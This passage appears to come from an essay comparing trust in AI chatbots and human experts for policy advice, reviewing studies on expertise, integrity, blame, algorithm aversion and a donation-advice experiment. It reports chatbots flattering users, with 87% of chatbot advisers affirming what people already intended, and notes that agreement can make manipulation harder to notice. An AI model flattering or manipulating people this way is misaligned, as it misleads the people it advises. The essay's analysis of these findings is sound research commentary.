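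It is also unclear whether a company can betray anyone. Hawley doubted that the distinction between trust and reliance applies to groups. Bennett (2023), in *Trusting groups*, thinks an account based on commitments can answer her doubts. If Hawley was right, the voter could rely on OpenAI, much as she relies on its software, but could not trust it. She could still complain to the company or stop using its software.

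### Expertise, integrity and benevolence

Friederike Hendriks, Dorothe Kienhues and Rainer Bromme published a questionnaire in 2015 that psychologists use to measure how trustworthy people find an expert. It covers expertise, integrity and benevolence.

A chatbot's expertise is broad and uneven. It can summarise both Kholodilin's review and the ordinance within a minute, which few economists could do. But its competence can vary with things that shouldn't matter. In de la Fuente and colleagues' audit, the same election questions got better answers in English than in Spanish. A bilingual economist would still know her subject in either language.

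A person has integrity if she keeps to standards such as honesty even when doing so harms her own interests. A chatbot has nothing to lose, so the nearest equivalent is behaving the same way whoever is asking and whoever runs the service. xAI's chatbot Grok was instructed to ignore some criticism of Musk and Trump, a change the company blamed on one employee. The case suggests how easily this consistency can be lost. An employer can put pressure on an economist, but it can't change her opinions overnight without her noticing.

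Benevolence is the hardest of the three to apply to an AI. If Ryan is right that a chatbot has no goodwill, the voter has to ask whether the people who built and run it want her to be well informed. They may want this and also want her to enjoy the conversation, and she can't see which aim they put first when the two conflicted.

### Who answers for bad advice

An economist who misreports the research on rent control risks her reputation among colleagues, while a chatbot has no reputation apart from its developer's. This difference is smaller in practice because human experts often keep their reputations after making bad political forecasts. Philip Tetlock collected forecasts from 284 experts over about two decades and reported in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) that the better-known experts tended to be less accurate.

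When a person and an AI share the work, people seem to hold the person responsible. In *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows*, Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026) tested this with 157 people who asked a simulated university adviser to plan their courses. In some versions, the adviser at first missed an invalid course. Then either the adviser corrected the mistake, alone or after asking an AI to check the plan, or an AI monitoring the conversation flagged it. Everyone ended up with a valid schedule.

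In a study of course planning, advisers who had made a mistake lost trust, and people were less willing to use them again. Trust in the AI did not rise when it caught the mistake. The loss of trust in the adviser looked smaller when an AI was involved, but this could be due to chance. Course planning is very different from politics, and participants never dealt with the AI directly. If the result also holds in politics, a council member who used a chatbot to explain Measure E would be blamed for its errors and get no credit for having it check her work.

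### Who is speaking, and to whom

Years of experience with a chatbot are a weaker reason to trust it than years of experience with a human expert, because a company can replace the model underneath and keep the chatbot's name. A voter who has trusted a chatbot for two years may have been using several models. Even one model can give the same person different answers, as ChatGPT did in Liberties' Hungarian test. An economist may change her mind about rent caps, but she is still the same person, and the voter can ask her why.

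Lange lists freedom from social and economic pressure as one reason AI authorities are attractive. The software has no career to protect, but the companies that train and sell it are under both kinds of pressure. A voter can find out who employs an economist and who paid for her study, but no one publishes a comparable account of the choices that shaped a chatbot's answer about rents.

An economist's article is also the same for every reader. Landlords and tenants can both read it and complain about it, while a chatbot writes each of them a separate answer that the other doesn't see. Human advisers adapt to their listeners too, especially in private, so this is a difference of degree. The best direct measurement of it comes from the donation experiment by Maier and colleagues, in which 87% of chatbot advisers affirmed what the person was inclined to do, compared with 47% of human advisers.

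### Aversion and appreciation

Before chatbots, psychologists had found that people could be too harsh on algorithms or rather fond of them. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey asked people to bet on forecasts of, for example, how well business students would do. People who had seen a statistical model make forecasts, including mistaken ones, were less likely to bet on it than people who hadn't, even when they had also seen it beat a human forecaster.

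In *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019), Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore gave people the same numerical advice, such as an estimate of a stranger's weight from a photograph, but told some that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from people. Those who thought it came from an algorithm moved their own estimates further towards it. This preference for the algorithm weakened when people had to choose between its advice and their own judgment.

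Dietvorst's and Logg's results fit together fairly well, because Dietvorst's participants had seen the algorithm make mistakes and Logg's hadn't. Jones and colleagues found a similar pattern with GPT-5. People at first trusted it much more than untrained human advisers, but much of that difference disappeared once they saw it make mistakes. A voter who asks an AI about rents seldom learns whether its answer was wrong, so she is closer to Logg's participants. But the older algorithms only returned a number, while an AI adviser can also argue with her, flatter her and discuss what she owes her neighbours.

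### The donation experiment

Maier and colleagues' experiment offers a closer comparison because people talked live with either GPT-5.5 or another participant about how much to donate, a decision with no correct answer. About 423 of the 572 participants made that decision, and the others served as human advisers.

| | GPT-5.5 | Another participant |
|---|---|---|
| Trustworthiness (1 to 7) | 5.64 | 4.35 |
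| Perceived sycophancy (1 to 7) | 5.68 | 4.81 |
| Average words written by the adviser | 525 | 65 |
| Advisers who suggested a sum | 64% | 33% |
| Average sum suggested | £36.70 | £35.90 |
| Average donation | £25.80 | £28.30 |

The differences in donations could be due to chance, including the differences from the £30.40 that people with no adviser gave. The gaps in the ratings were far too large to be due to chance, though the gap in sycophancy (0.63 standard deviations) was about two-thirds the size of the gap in trust.

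The trust score averaged participants' ratings of whether the adviser consistently gave its best answer, was honest, was competent, and was loyal, with motives in the person's best interest. Two or three of these four items concern character, which Ryan says an AI doesn't have. Participants who knew they were talking to ChatGPT still rated it highly. The paper reports only the average, so it doesn't show whether they considered the chatbot loyal or mostly just competent.

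The ratings also suggest that people took agreement as a sign of good faith. Those who found their adviser more sycophantic tended to think it less manipulative, whether it was an AI (a correlation of −0.41) or a person (−0.40). If so, an adviser could make manipulation harder to notice by first agreeing with the person.

Trust can't change a decision much if the advice is close to what the person already planned. Suppose someone plans to give £30 and her adviser suggests £36.70. If she moves three-tenths of the way towards the suggestion, she gives £32. If she trusts the adviser twice as much and moves six-tenths of the way, she gives £34, a difference too small for this experiment to detect. The chatbot and the human advisers suggested nearly the same sums, and people's first preferences strongly predicted what they finally gave.

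The experiment is therefore good evidence that a large difference in stated trust need not change behaviour, but weak evidence that trust makes no difference when an adviser disagrees with the person. It also doesn't rule out moderate effects, since the published figures imply that talking to the chatbot rather than nobody could have lowered the average donation by up to about £10 or raised it by up to about £1. When advice does push in one direction, people can follow an AI as readily as a person. In an earlier study that Maier and colleagues cite, Margarita Leib and colleagues found that advice promoting dishonesty made people more dishonest whether it came from an AI or a person.

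The human advisers were ordinary participants with no knowledge of charities, so the comparison provides little evidence about trust in experts. Only 64% of participants with a human adviser believed they had talked to a human, although Maier and colleagues had promised that there was no deception. The differences in trust and sycophancy remained when the researchers looked only at those who believed this.

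### Health information

Studies of health information compare AI with professionals, though health differs from policy because people mostly share the goal of getting well. Sun, Ma and colleagues (2025) showed 142 people answers to health questions written by either a language model or human professionals, and labelled each answer as AI or human regardless of who wrote it. A laboratory study with 40 people used the same combinations of source and label.

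Participants trusted the language model's texts more than the professionals', but they trusted texts labelled as human more than those labelled as AI. Whether the question was general, about symptoms or about treatment made no significant difference. Readers seem to have liked the way the model wrote but preferred the idea of a human author. When someone asks a chatbot, these two effects partly offset each other.

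This may be why studies of trust in AI often seem to contradict each other. Researchers who vary only the label tend to find that people prefer humans. When people hold a real conversation with a chatbot, as in the donation experiment, its longer and better-informed answers count in its favour. But labels have had little detectable effect on policy messages, so the preference for a human label may be weaker there.

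### Chatbots, politicians and scientists

Slachmuijlder's *More people trust chatbots than elected leaders* reports a survey of 1,052 people in 68 countries by the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation. In the survey, 58% said they trusted their chatbot to act in their best interests, and 28% said the same of elected officials. The gap is 30 percentage points, or about twice as many people, which the article incorrectly describes as 30% more people. The survey also found that 38% agreed AI could make better decisions on their behalf than government representatives.

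The headline finding is true of these participants, but they took part in structured online discussions about AI, which probably attract people who use it. The survey also asked about "their" chatbot, which people can choose and replace, but about elected officials in general, including those they voted against. It pooled countries with very different governments. And someone who trusts a chatbot to look after their interests when they plan a holiday may not believe what it says about taxes.

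According to Slachmuijlder, survey participants trusted the companies that make chatbots 23 percent less than the chatbots. Ryan would recommend trusting the companies more, since a company can have obligations to its users and a chatbot can't. Most participants did not believe that AI genuinely cares about them. Many people therefore seem to expect a chatbot to serve them well without goodwill, as they might expect a satnav to. This is reliance in Baier's sense, although the survey used the word "trust".

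Slachmuijlder gives no figure for scientists, but in October 2024 Pew Research Center found that 76% of Americans had at least a fair amount of confidence in scientists to act in the public's best interests. Enock and Margetts asked the same British respondents about chatbots and experts, and found that respondents trusted experts more on most topics. Together these surveys suggest that people trust chatbots less than scientists but more than politicians. However, this ranking combines answers from different people to different questions. A survey that asked the same people how much they trust all three sources on the same policy would test it much better.

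### Which differences hold for policy advice

For policy advice in particular, the evidence varies a good deal from one difference to the next.

| Difference between an AI and a human adviser | Evidence about policy or politics |
|---|---|
| The AI supplies more claims, faster | Direct, from Hackenburg and colleagues' contests with debaters and canvassers |
| People say they trust human experts more | Fairly direct, from Enock and Margetts's survey of one country |
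| The AI agrees with people more | Inferred from donations; tests on political questions had no human advisers for comparison |
| People react more strongly to an AI's errors | Inferred from forecasts and puzzles |
| People blame the human when an AI shares the work | Inferred from course planning |

Some differences between AI advisers and human experts don't depend on experimental results. Developers can replace a model without changing its name, and chatbots write each user a private answer, whatever the subject. Surveys can't settle whether an AI can betray anyone, because that is a question about what trust is.

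None of these studies made the comparison voters most need, in which people discuss a ballot measure with either a housing economist or a chatbot, rate how much they trust that adviser, and then vote. Until someone runs that experiment, any claim that citizens trust AI more or less than experts on policy rests on what people say in surveys and how they use other kinds of advice.
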